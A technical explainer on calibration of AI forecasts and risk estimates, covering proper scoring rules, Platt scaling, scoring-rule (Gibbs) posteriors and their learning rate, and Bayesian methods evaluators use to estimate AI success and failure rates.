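# Scoring-rule-based Bayesian updating and the calibration of AI forecasts and risk estimates

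## What does it mean to calibrate forecasts and risk estimates from an AI system?

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters were the first to face the problem of calibration. It now arises for AI systems in two different ways. The systems state probabilities about elections, patients and job applicants, and evaluators estimate probabilities about the systems themselves.

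An *event forecast* is a probability that an AI system states for an event in the world. In *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), a study of an AI hiring platform, a model estimates the chance that a worker will still be with the firm after 90 days. Once the 90 days have passed, someone can check whether the worker stayed. Forecasts that a candidate will win an election or that a patient will deteriorate overnight can also be checked against what happened. Over time, the forecaster collects many stated probabilities, each paired with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

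A *risk estimate* is an evaluator's figure for how often an AI system fails or does harm. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, which found that leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. A figure like that is accurate if it matches the frequency of errors in further use, on the questions voters actually ask, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. An evaluator who estimates a failure rate of r is in effect forecasting, with probability r, that the next output will fail. The mathematics of event forecasts therefore applies to risk estimates too, with the same probability repeated for every output.

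### Calibrated is not the same as accurate

Write X for the stated probability and Y for the outcome. A forecaster is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | X = s) = s, for every value s that the forecaster uses.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give this definition alongside the UK Met Office's explanation that, over the long run, it should rain on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. A single dry day therefore doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. They also reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time. Chance alone typically moves a frequency based on 15 days by about 13 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasts were a little too low.

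How well calibrated forecasts appear can also depend on the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted observed frequencies against stated probabilities for 86 rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger, and got drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They instead fit a curve that never falls as the stated probability rises, and let the fitting procedure choose the bins.

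Suppose half the questions in a set are of kind A, where the event happens 90% of the time, and half are of kind B, where it happens 10% of the time. The overall base rate is 50%. Four forecasters answer every question.

| Forecaster | Forecast for kind A | Forecast for kind B | Calibrated? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | 0.250 |
| Hedger | 0.70 | 0.30 | no | 0.130 |
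| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 | no | 0.098 |
| Informed | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes | 0.090 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every event 50% and half of the events happen, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which events to prepare for. The hedger is not calibrated, since its 70% events happen 90% of the time, yet its average squared error is about half the base-rate forecaster's. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a calibrated predictor can have poor accuracy and a reasonably accurate one need not be calibrated.

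A base rate is more useful as a risk estimate than as a forecast. The evaluator wants to know how often the system fails, and the base rate gives that frequency even if it cannot identify which outputs will fail.

### Scores that reward honesty

The last column of the table is the *Brier score*: for a yes-or-no event, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". To see that the Brier score qualifies, take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q and who may state any probability p. The expected penalty is

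q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Differentiate with respect to p:

−2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q).

The derivative is negative when p is below q, zero at q, and positive above q, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting its actual belief, p = q.

Penalizing the absolute difference instead of the squared difference encourages forecasters to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected absolute penalty is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

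A *proper scoring rule* penalizes a probabilistic forecast based on the outcome, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Besides the Brier score, the best-known strictly proper rule is the *log score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the density) that the forecast assigned to the outcome. Both are losses here, so lower is better. Some of the literature uses the opposite sign, including *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2023), where higher scores are better.

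Every proper score puts a forecaster who knows the true probabilities first, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. In the table, the overconfident forecaster beats the hedger on the Brier score, with a penalty of 0.098 against 0.130, but the hedger wins on the log score (with natural logarithms), 0.441 to 0.470. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit and is very large on the one occasion in ten when a 99% forecast fails.

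### What a score is made of

A single average score mixes calibration with other things. Meteorologists separate them with a decomposition that *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) traces to Allan Murphy's work on the Brier score in 1973:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For the Brier score the algebra is short. Let C be the true frequency of the event among cases with the same stated probability, and let m be the overall base rate. Then

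E(X − Y)² = E(X − C)² − E(C − m)² + m(1 − m).

This holds because the mean of Y given X is C. The expected squared error is therefore the expected squared difference between X and C plus the expected squared difference between Y and C. The second term equals the variance of Y, m(1 − m), minus the variance of C.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability X and the frequency C with which the event happens when X is stated. Discrimination, also called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) states that miscalibration is zero exactly when X = C, and discrimination is zero exactly when C always equals the base rate. The uncertainty term is irreducible in the sense that it depends only on the outcomes, so no forecaster can change it. The score can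 still be lower than the uncertainty term, because discrimination is subtracted in the score. A forecaster with perfect foresight has a discrimination term as large as the uncertainty term and scores zero.

For the hedger, the three parts are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.25, and the score in the table is 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.13. The informed forecaster has the same discrimination and no miscalibration, so the two differ only by the hedger's 0.04 of avoidable loss. For a risk estimate r, discrimination is zero by construction, and the expected Brier score is (r − m)² + m(1 − m), where m is the true failure rate. The evaluator's only avoidable error is therefore (r − m)², the squared distance between the estimate and the true failure rate.

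Murphy's original formula is exact only when forecasters use a limited set of values, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a version that works for any proper score. They recalibrate the forecasts, score them again, and take the improvement as the measure of miscalibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with nearly the same title, adds that a strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts leaves discrimination unchanged, so such a transformation can remove miscalibration but can't distinguish between cases that were given the same forecast.

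### Recalibration maps and Platt scaling

A *recalibration map* is a function that turns a stated probability into a corrected one. The ideal map sends each stated value to its true frequency C. For the hedger, it sends 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1. In practice nobody knows C, so whoever recalibrates the forecasts has to use past outcomes to choose a map from a manageable set.

The most common set has two parameters. Take the log-odds of the stated probability, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), multiply by a slope a, add an intercept b, and convert back to a probability:

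corrected p = σ(a · logit(p) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is *Platt scaling*. A slope above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which helps a forecaster who hedges. A slope between 0 and 1 pulls them towards 50%, and the intercept moves them all up or down. The hedger's log-odds are ±0.85 and should be ±2.20, so a slope of 2.59 with no intercept corrects them completely.

John Platt devised the method for a type of classifier whose raw outputs are distances, not probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that applying the original method directly to probabilities will make a calibrated forecaster miscalibrated. Applying it to log-odds avoids this, because a = 1 and b = 0 then leave every forecast unchanged.

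AI forecasting systems use the log-odds form. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits a and b by minimising the log score on past questions. It also tries a separate offset for each of the nine question sources in one benchmark. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that an older method, averaging several forecasts on the log-odds scale and then multiplying the average by a constant above 1, is Platt scaling without an intercept.

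When fitted to data, the map can reduce calibration error considerably. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to seven models. Calibration error fell for all seven, by factors of 5.1 to 10.9 for the four that had not received the paper's own training. Ranking ability barely changed, as the decomposition predicts. On the hiring platform, the average gap between predicted and observed retention fell from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at another and from 6.3 to 3.8 at a third.

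A slope that has not been fitted to data can make forecasts worse. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, which suggests moving their forecasts further from it, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed slope of √3 for that reason. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542, so the general tendency to hedge was a poor guide to correcting that set of forecasts.

### Bayes' rule when every candidate is wrong

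Each pair (a, b) is a complete candidate correction, and the set of all such pairs is the simplest predictive class for an AI forecaster. A Bayesian does not pick one pair at once. The Bayesian spreads a *prior* over the class, meaning a weight for each candidate before seeing the data, and then lets the outcomes shift the weights. With θ for a candidate and y for the outcomes, Bayes' rule is

π(θ | y) = π(θ) p(y; θ) / ∫ π(t) p(y; t) dt.

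Here π(θ) is the prior weight of candidate θ, and p(y; θ), the *likelihood*, is the probability that θ assigned to the outcomes that occurred. Each candidate's new weight is its prior weight times its likelihood, rescaled using the integral over all candidates t so that the new weights sum to one. These new weights are the *posterior*.

Suppose there are only two candidates, "leave the forecasts alone" and "use slope 2.59", with equal prior weight. An AI system gives 70% to each of ten events, and nine of them happen. Under the first candidate, that sequence has probability 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or 0.012. The second candidate turns each 70% into 90%, so the sequence has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.039. The second candidate's posterior weight therefore rises from one half to 76%. The *posterior predictive* for an eleventh such event is the average of the two candidates' forecasts, weighted by their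 posterior weights, which is about 85%.

This reasoning ordinarily assumes that one of the candidates is true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no value of θ reproduces the process that generated the data. For an AI forecaster, that process includes the questions and the system's stated probabilities as well as the outcomes, and two parameters will rarely capture it. If a system hedges about elections and is overconfident about medicine, for example, no single slope is right for both. The gaps of 3.8 to 5.9 points that remained at the hiring firms may be noise, or they may reflect a curve that a straight line on the log-odds scale cannot fit. More data would help to tell which, but Jewson notes that extra data generally do not cure misspecification.

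What the posterior does instead is settle on the least bad candidate, in one particular sense of bad. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true distribution g to a candidate's distribution p is

KL(g, p) = E[log g(Y)] − E[log p(Y; θ)],

with both averages taken under g. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. The first term does not involve θ at all, and the second is the candidate's expected log score. So the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence is simply the one with the lowest expected log score.

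Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that an ordinary posterior gathers around the closest candidate as data accumulate. Their theorem assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, enough prior weight near that candidate, and a class that is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual requirement on the prior is not enough by itself.

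Ordinary Bayesian updating therefore already uses a particular score, the logarithmic score. If the class contains only the hedger and the overconfident forecaster from the table, the posterior concentrates on the hedger after enough independent questions, because the log odds in the hedger's favour grow by 0.028 per question on average. Someone who cares about the Brier score would prefer the overconfident forecaster. A scoring-rule posterior allows for such preferences by weighting candidates by a chosen score instead of the likelihood. Its target is the *predictive optimum*, θ*, the member of the class with the lowest expected value of that score.

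Updating toward the best score does not always yield calibrated probabilities. It would if the class contained every conceivable forecaster, because the truth has the lowest expected score and is calibrated. Many people assume the same is true of realistic classes, and Błasiok and colleagues, who cite the user guide of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn as an example, show that this does not hold in general. It does not hold for the class of two either. Whichever score is used to choose between them, the winner's stated probabilities miss the true frequencies, by 20 points for the hedger and by 9 for the overconfident forecaster. A tightly concentrated posterior also doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty about the correction is right. Jewson explains that under misspecification, a Bayesian's 95% interval for the slope need not contain the best slope in 95% of repeated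 samples.

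## How does a scoring rule take the place of the likelihood in a Bayesian update?

A scoring-rule update keeps the form of Bayes' rule but replaces the likelihood with a number that shrinks as a candidate's total penalty grows. Let S(θ) be the sum of the scores that candidate θ receives over all the questions. The scoring-rule posterior is

π(θ | y) = π(θ) exp(−w S(θ)) / Z, where Z = ∫ π(t) exp(−w S(t)) dt.

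Z rescales the weights as before. The positive number w is the *learning rate*, which sets how strongly the scores count relative to the prior.

Ordinary updating is the special case of the log score with w = 1. Each question then adds −log p(yᵢ; θ) to the sum, so

exp(−S(θ)) = exp(log p(y₁; θ) + … + log p(yₙ; θ)) = p(y₁; θ) × … × p(yₙ; θ),

which is the likelihood for n independent questions. Someone who prefers the Brier score replaces S(θ) and leaves the rest of the formula alone.

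### Twenty questions at 90%

Suppose an AI system gives a 90% probability to each of 20 events, and 14 of them happen. An evaluator considers three corrected values, 0.9 (no correction), 0.8 and 0.7, and gives each a prior weight of one third. Over the 20 events, a corrected value p has a total log score of −14 ln p − 6 ln(1 − p) and a total Brier score of 14(1 − p)² + 6p².

| Corrected value | Summed log score | Summed Brier score | Weight: log, w = 1 | Weight: Brier, w = 1 | Weight: Brier, w = 2 |
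|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.29 | 5.00 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 12.78 | 4.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 12.22 | 4.20 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

For the Brier score with w = 1, the three exponentials are exp(−5.0) = 0.0067, exp(−4.4) = 0.0123 and exp(−4.2) = 0.0150. The equal priors cancel, so dividing each exponential by their total, 0.0340, gives the weights.

All three posteriors rank the candidates in the same order, but they differ in how much weight they give the original 90%. The weight on 0.7 is about 22 times the weight on 0.9 under the log score, but only about twice as large under the Brier score with w = 1. The difference comes from the six events that didn't happen, each of which adds 2.30 points to the 0.9 candidate's penalty under the log score but only 0.81 under the Brier score.

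The posterior predictive probability for a 21st event of the same kind is 74% with the log score, 78% with the Brier score and w = 1, and 76% with the Brier score and w = 2.

### A trade-off between score and prior

The same posterior also solves a minimisation problem. Let ν be any distribution of weights over the candidates. A good ν should favour candidates with low scores, but it should not stray from the prior without reason. One way to balance the two aims is to choose the ν that minimises

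w E_ν[S(θ)] + KL(ν, π).

The first term is the expected summed score when θ is drawn from ν, times w. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ν to the prior, E_ν[log ν(θ) − log π(θ)]. Putting both terms under one average gives

E_ν[log ν(θ) − log(π(θ) exp(−w S(θ)))] = KL(ν, posterior) − log Z,

because π(θ) exp(−w S(θ)) is the posterior times Z. Z does not depend on ν, and the divergence is zero only when ν equals the posterior, so the posterior is the unique minimiser. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, proves the underlying inequality in a few lines and calls it well known.

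In the example, with the Brier score and w = 1, keeping the prior gives a total of 4.53, all of it from the expected score. Moving all the weight to 0.7 lowers the expected score to 4.20 but adds a divergence of ln 3, or 1.10, for a total of 5.30. The posterior has an expected score of 4.43 and a divergence of 0.05, for a total of 4.48, the lowest possible.

This derivation doesn't require any candidate to be true. Jewson therefore treats it as an alternative justification for ordinary Bayesian updating under misspecification, provided one accepts that the two terms measure what a good posterior should achieve. But the derivation doesn't explain why the penalty for moving away from the prior should be the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than one of the many other divergences.

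### Why the update is exponential

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, answer with a requirement they call coherence. An evaluator who updates on ten questions, and then uses the result as the prior for ten more, should end with the same weights as one who updates on all 20 at once. If ψ(S, π) is the posterior that a rule produces from summed scores S and prior π, coherence means

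ψ(S₂, ψ(S₁, π)) = ψ(S₁ + S₂, π).

They prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfies this.

A shorter argument also gives the exponential form. Suppose an update multiplies the odds between two candidates by f(d), where d is the difference between their summed scores. Updating on two batches in turn, with differences d₁ and d₂, multiplies the odds by f(d₁) f(d₂), while updating on both at once multiplies them by f(d₁ + d₂). Coherence requires these to be equal. The only functions that satisfy this equation and fall as d grows are f(d) = exp(−wd), with w positive.

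Other plausible rules give different results depending on how the data are batched. One such rule divides each prior weight by 1 + S(θ). If the 20 questions are split into two batches of ten with seven events each, the Brier scores in each batch are 2.5 for the 0.9 candidate and 2.1 for the 0.7 candidate. Updating batch by batch multiplies the odds on 0.7 against 0.9 by 1.27, but updating once on all 20 multiplies them by 1.15. Forecasting questions resolve at different times, so under this rule the correction would depend on how often someone ran the update.

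Coherence is not sufficient by itself, since a rule that always returns the prior is coherent too. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, set out the further conditions:

- Removing some candidates leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged, whether the removal comes before or after the update.
- Raising a candidate's penalty lowers its weight.
- A penalty that all candidates share has no effect.

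They prove the result for possibility theory, in which the largest weight, rather than the sum of the weights, equals one. Their conditions mirror those Bissiri and colleagues use for probabilities, and the proof does not determine w.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, give a second argument for the same divergence, based on the requirement that independent problems stay independent. If an evaluator corrects election forecasts and medical forecasts separately, with independent priors and scores that are added together, then election results should not change the medical correction. Among a standard class of penalties, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence guarantees this. They add that the requirement is unreasonable when the problems are linked, for example in dependent time series.

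Whether coherence is worth insisting on depends on the prior. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) attributes the appeal of coherence to two assumptions, that the prior should be taken at face value and that computing power is unlimited, and it allows posteriors that are not coherent. An evaluator who chose a prior over slopes for convenience might reasonably give up coherence to limit the damage from a bad prior. Coherence also requires a fixed learning rate, as *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) points out. If the evaluator recalculates the learning rate w after each batch, the two routes can again lead to different weights.

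### From Gibbs posteriors to focused prediction

In 1988, Arnold Zellner derived Bayes' rule as a solution to an optimisation problem. In his account, an updating rule turns information from the prior and the data into a posterior, and only Bayes' rule loses none of that information. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif object that this result depends on how Zellner measured information. By his measure, a distribution counts as losing information even if it is concentrated more tightly on the true value than the Bayesian posterior is.

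Zhang studied distributions over candidates that minimise the expected log score plus a multiple of the divergence from the prior, without assuming that the true distribution was among the candidates. He used "posterior" for any distribution over candidates that depends on the data. In related work that year he allowed general losses, and the resulting distribution became known as a *Gibbs posterior*, after the exponential weights of statistical mechanics.

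Jiang and Tanner (2008), in *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining*, applied the idea to classification, with the error rate as the loss. In their small example, the likelihood leads to the worse classifier. A variable x equals 0 three quarters of the time, and +1 and −1 an eighth of the time each. The event happens whenever x is not 0. The candidates are logistic regressions, whose log-odds are a straight line in x, so none can give a high probability at both ends and a low one in the middle. The likelihood-based posterior settles on a flat forecast of 25%. If a case is classified as an event only when its probability exceeds 50%, this forecast misses every event and is wrong 25% of the time. A rising line can classify the events at x = +1 correctly and be wrong only 12.5% of the time.

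However, the better classifier forecasts poorly. Jiang and Tanner's example line gives the event a probability of 33% when x = 0, where it never happens, and 15% when x = −1, where it always does. The error rate depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, so it does not reward accurate probabilities.

Bissiri and colleagues turned the Gibbs posterior into a general theory of belief updating that allows any loss connecting the data to the quantity of interest, such as a median or a grouping of observations into clusters. Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2020) then applied the method to probabilistic forecasting in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*. Their candidates are complete predictive distributions, and the loss is a proper scoring rule chosen for the kind of accuracy the user needs. They write scores as rewards, so their exponent has a plus sign where the formula above has a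 minus.

The same formula appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a machine learning method's error on new data. Wang and Yang (2026) use it to obtain such bounds for neural networks in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues distinguish their method, which deals with distributions, from PAC-Bayes, which usually deals with point predictions.

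### What the learning rate means

Setting w = 2 has the same effect as counting every question twice, so the last column of the table is also the posterior for 40 questions and 28 events with w = 1. The posterior approaches the prior as w approaches zero, and it concentrates on the candidate with the best score in the sample as w grows. Jiang and Tanner relate 1/w to temperature in statistical mechanics, where particles settle into the lowest-energy state as a system cools.

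A likelihood has a fixed scale because a candidate's probabilities for all possible outcomes must sum to one. If a candidate gives an event 70% and its absence 30%, doubling its log scores amounts to using 0.49 and 0.09, which don't sum to one. A score's scale is not fixed in this way. Glenn Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "event" and "no event", so it is exactly twice the version used here. The two versions rank every set of forecasts identically, but with w = 1, one gives the 0.7 candidate a weight of 0.44 and the other gives it 0.53.

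One could try to choose w so that the Brier posterior is as wide as the ordinary one. Bissiri and Walker (2009), in *On Bayesian Learning from Bernoulli Observations*, supply the necessary formula for yes-or-no events with a single unknown frequency θ. With many questions, the variance of the log-score posterior is about θ(1 − θ)/n. For the Brier score, their formula gives 1/(2wn), whatever the frequency is. The two match when

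w = 1 / (2θ(1 − θ)),

which is 2 at a frequency of 50%, 2.4 at 70% and 5.6 at 90%. No single learning rate works for all of them.

Bissiri and Walker take this as an argument for the log score. They want the posterior to narrow at a rate that reflects only how much information the data carry about θ, and they show that only the log score meets this requirement. The multiplier of 1 follows from a further argument about expected losses. Their reasoning is persuasive when all the questions share one frequency and the candidates include it. It does not settle which score to use when every candidate is wrong, because different scores can then favour different candidates.

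For a numerical quantity, w can stand in for a missing assumption about noise. If observations are normally distributed around θ with variance σ², the log score is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so squared error with w = 1/(2σ²) reproduces Bayes' rule. Someone who specifies only the squared error has left out σ² and has to account for it by choosing w.

Choosing the learning rate w to maximise Z, much as Bayesians often compare models, does not work either. Brier scores are never negative, so Z only falls as w rises and is largest at w = 0, where the data have no influence. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif prove the corresponding result in possibility theory and conclude that "one cannot learn how well one knows something" from this quantity alone. w has to be set by some other standard, such as how much the best-scoring correction would vary between repeated samples.

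### Weights that are not conditional probabilities

An ordinary posterior is a conditional probability, derived from a joint distribution over candidates and outcomes by conditioning on the outcomes that occurred. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that a loss-based posterior has this form only if w times the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from a term that depends only on the data. They argue that in every other case the loss-based posterior is a "decision posterior", a rule for spreading weight over candidates, and that its weights should not be read as beliefs about which candidate is right.

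The Brier score fails their condition in the 20-question example. With w = 1, adding exp(−score) over the two possible outcomes of one question gives 1.43 for the 0.9 candidate and 1.53 for the 0.7 candidate, where a likelihood would give 1 for both. Dividing by these totals produces a likelihood but changes the candidates. The 0.9 candidate then gives the event a probability of 69%, which is the closest of the three candidates' new probabilities to 14 out of 20. The new posterior would therefore favour leaving the forecasts at 90%, the option with the worst Brier score of the three.

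Without a likelihood, Bayesians also lose their usual way of comparing two classes of models, the *Bayes factor*, which is the ratio of the classes' normalising constants. In the example, the normalising constant Z is 0.011. If a programmer subtracts the lowest summed score, 4.2, from all three candidates' summed scores to avoid numerical problems, Z becomes 0.76 but the posterior stays the same. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore recommend comparing models by the scores of their forecasts on later data, which such adjustments cannot affect.

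They also point out that someone who only minimised expected score would put all the weight on 0.7. The penalty for moving away from the prior keeps some weight on 0.8 and 0.9, and they interpret the prior as a default rule rather than a belief.

Defenders reply that the update is about which value has the lowest expected loss under the true process, rather than which value is true. Bissiri and colleagues define the target this way, and here it is the predictive optimum θ*. An evaluator can have beliefs about which correction would score best in the long run without believing that any correction is exactly right, and outcomes are evidence about which one would score best. Defenders add that the ordinary posterior is also hard to justify when no candidate is true, and quote the statistician Michael Goldstein's remark that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case".

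Other supporters disagree about how much to claim. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* acknowledges that its posterior need not come from conditioning a joint model. It defends the posterior as coherent but warns that the coverage of its intervals is not guaranteed without calibration. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) sets a stricter standard, under which users must be prepared to offer bets at the odds their posterior implies. This requires a learning rate properly weighed against the prior.

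McAlinn and Takanashi are right about the mathematics, but the advantage they claim for the likelihood is smaller than it seems for AI forecasts. A log-score posterior over Platt scaling maps is the conditional belief of someone who thinks one of those maps is exactly right, and few evaluators think that. The choice of w is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to read the weights as beliefs. An evaluator cannot report a 44% chance that 0.7 is the best of the three corrections when an equally defensible scale for the same score would make it 53%. The same change of scale moves the corrected forecast only from 78% to 76%, and later outcomes can test that forecast.

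## How do evaluators of AI systems update now, and when would a score change the answer?

Evaluators of AI systems who use Bayesian methods generally update with a likelihood. Most of their data are yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the system answered correctly or refused a harmful request. Their methods differ mainly in how many separate success rates they allow. Some evaluators avoid Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a non-Bayesian statistics toolkit for AI evaluation and leaves a Bayesian version to future work.

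### One rate for the whole test

The simplest method treats a test as n independent questions that the system answers correctly with the same probability θ. If s answers are correct, the likelihood is

θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s).

Evaluators usually pair this with a *Beta(a, b)* prior, whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + n − s). With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which gives every rate equal weight, and 14 correct answers out of 20, the posterior is Beta(15, 7), which has a mean of 68% and a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator counts failures instead of successes.

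Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared this Beta interval with the usual one, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. They drew 100 true rates, simulated 200 tests of each of four sizes for every rate, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. On tests of 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The usual interval also has zero width when a system answers every question correctly, whereas the Beta interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 runs from 84% to nearly 100%.

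The Beta interval had about the right coverage even on small tests, but so did the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula from 1927. The simulation also favoured the Beta method, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian coverage generally remained at least as good as the usual interval's.

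### A separate rate for every prompt

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, give each question its own probabilities. They run the system N times on every question and sort the answers into K categories, such as correct, partly correct and refusal. The likelihood is categorical, meaning that each run of a question falls into each category with a fixed probability. Runs are independent, and so are questions. The prior is a *Dirichlet* distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two categories. If it is uniform, the posterior mean for a category is

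(1 + number of answers in the category) / (K + N).

The evaluator then gives each category a weight and averages over the questions. When answers are either right or wrong and the average accuracy is A, the result is (1 + N·A) / (N + 2). This rises with A, so it ranks systems in the same order as average accuracy.

To test the method, Hariri and colleagues ran 11 language models 80 times on each problem in four sets of competition mathematics. They counted the runs a ranking needed to match the final one and stay there. On two of the sets, the Bayesian ranking needed about 44 and 27 runs on average, while rankings by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, needed about 70 and 49. On a third set, the Bayesian ranking did not settle within 80 runs. The comparison favours the Bayesian method because the final ranking was the Bayesian ranking after 80 runs, and pass@k measures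 something different.

The posterior adds a measure of uncertainty to average accuracy. In a simulation with 30 questions, separating a system with 60.8% accuracy from one with 62.1% at the paper's 95% standard took about 199 runs per question. An informative prior can reduce the number of runs needed, but it can also mislead. In simulations with old and new versions of the systems, a few runs of the old versions helped rank the new ones. But sixteen old runs per question made the rankings worse once more results for the new versions were available.

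Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, also give each prompt its own rate, with a binomial likelihood and a Beta posterior. They use these posteriors to calculate whatever summary the evaluator needs, such as the rate on the worst prompt or the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold. On 27 questions from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that requires web search, a single run passed 17. With repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6. Much of that gap is due to the difference in definition, since a question with a 60% pass rate will usually pass in a single run. The average pass rate is a fairer comparison, and it was 63% for the single run and 54% for the posterior.

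Evaluations that run each prompt only once have no equivalent of the worst-prompt summary. On 100 harmful requests, Kher and colleagues found a 90% posterior probability that the model refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. They also use the posterior to choose the next prompt to run, based on which is expected to reduce uncertainty most. Compared with running all prompts equally often, this saved 43–44% of the runs on two tests of AI agents and more than half on a test that compared two chatbots. It saved nothing on the harmful requests at a 95% threshold, because the model refused nearly all of them almost every time. The calculations treat the prompts as fixed and independent, which they list as a limitation.

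### Sharing information between groups

A single rate ignores differences between prompts, and separate rates ignore their similarities. A *hierarchical* model sits between the two. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, write the model for domains such as coding and reasoning as

correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), with logit(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ).

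In the second part, the domains' log-odds of success scatter around a common mean μ. Data from one domain therefore inform the estimates for the others, and the estimates for domains with little data move furthest towards the mean. Answers within a domain are independent given its success rate, and before the test the evaluator has no reason to expect any one domain to be easier than another.

Luettgau and colleagues fitted this model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (interval 83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers gives about 78% overall, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains. Which figure is right depends on how much coding and how much reasoning users want, so more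 data wouldn't settle it.

In another test, four models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, with ten repeats per task at each setting, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial likelihood fits such data poorly, so the researchers also fitted a *Beta-binomial* likelihood, in which success rates vary around the rate predicted by the rest of the statistical model. It fitted better on a criterion that estimates the log score on new data. Evaluators who choose between likelihoods this way already use a proper scoring rule.

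### Where the assumptions fail

An evaluator learns less from five questions about one passage than from five questions about five different passages. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with questions grouped by passage, only a Beta-binomial model with a separate rate for each passage gave intervals with the right coverage across test sizes.

Often nobody has labelled which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) group prompts by text similarity and give each group a shared rate. They ran two small language models 25 times on each prompt in four sets of attacks. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping them reduced prediction error by 4–73%.

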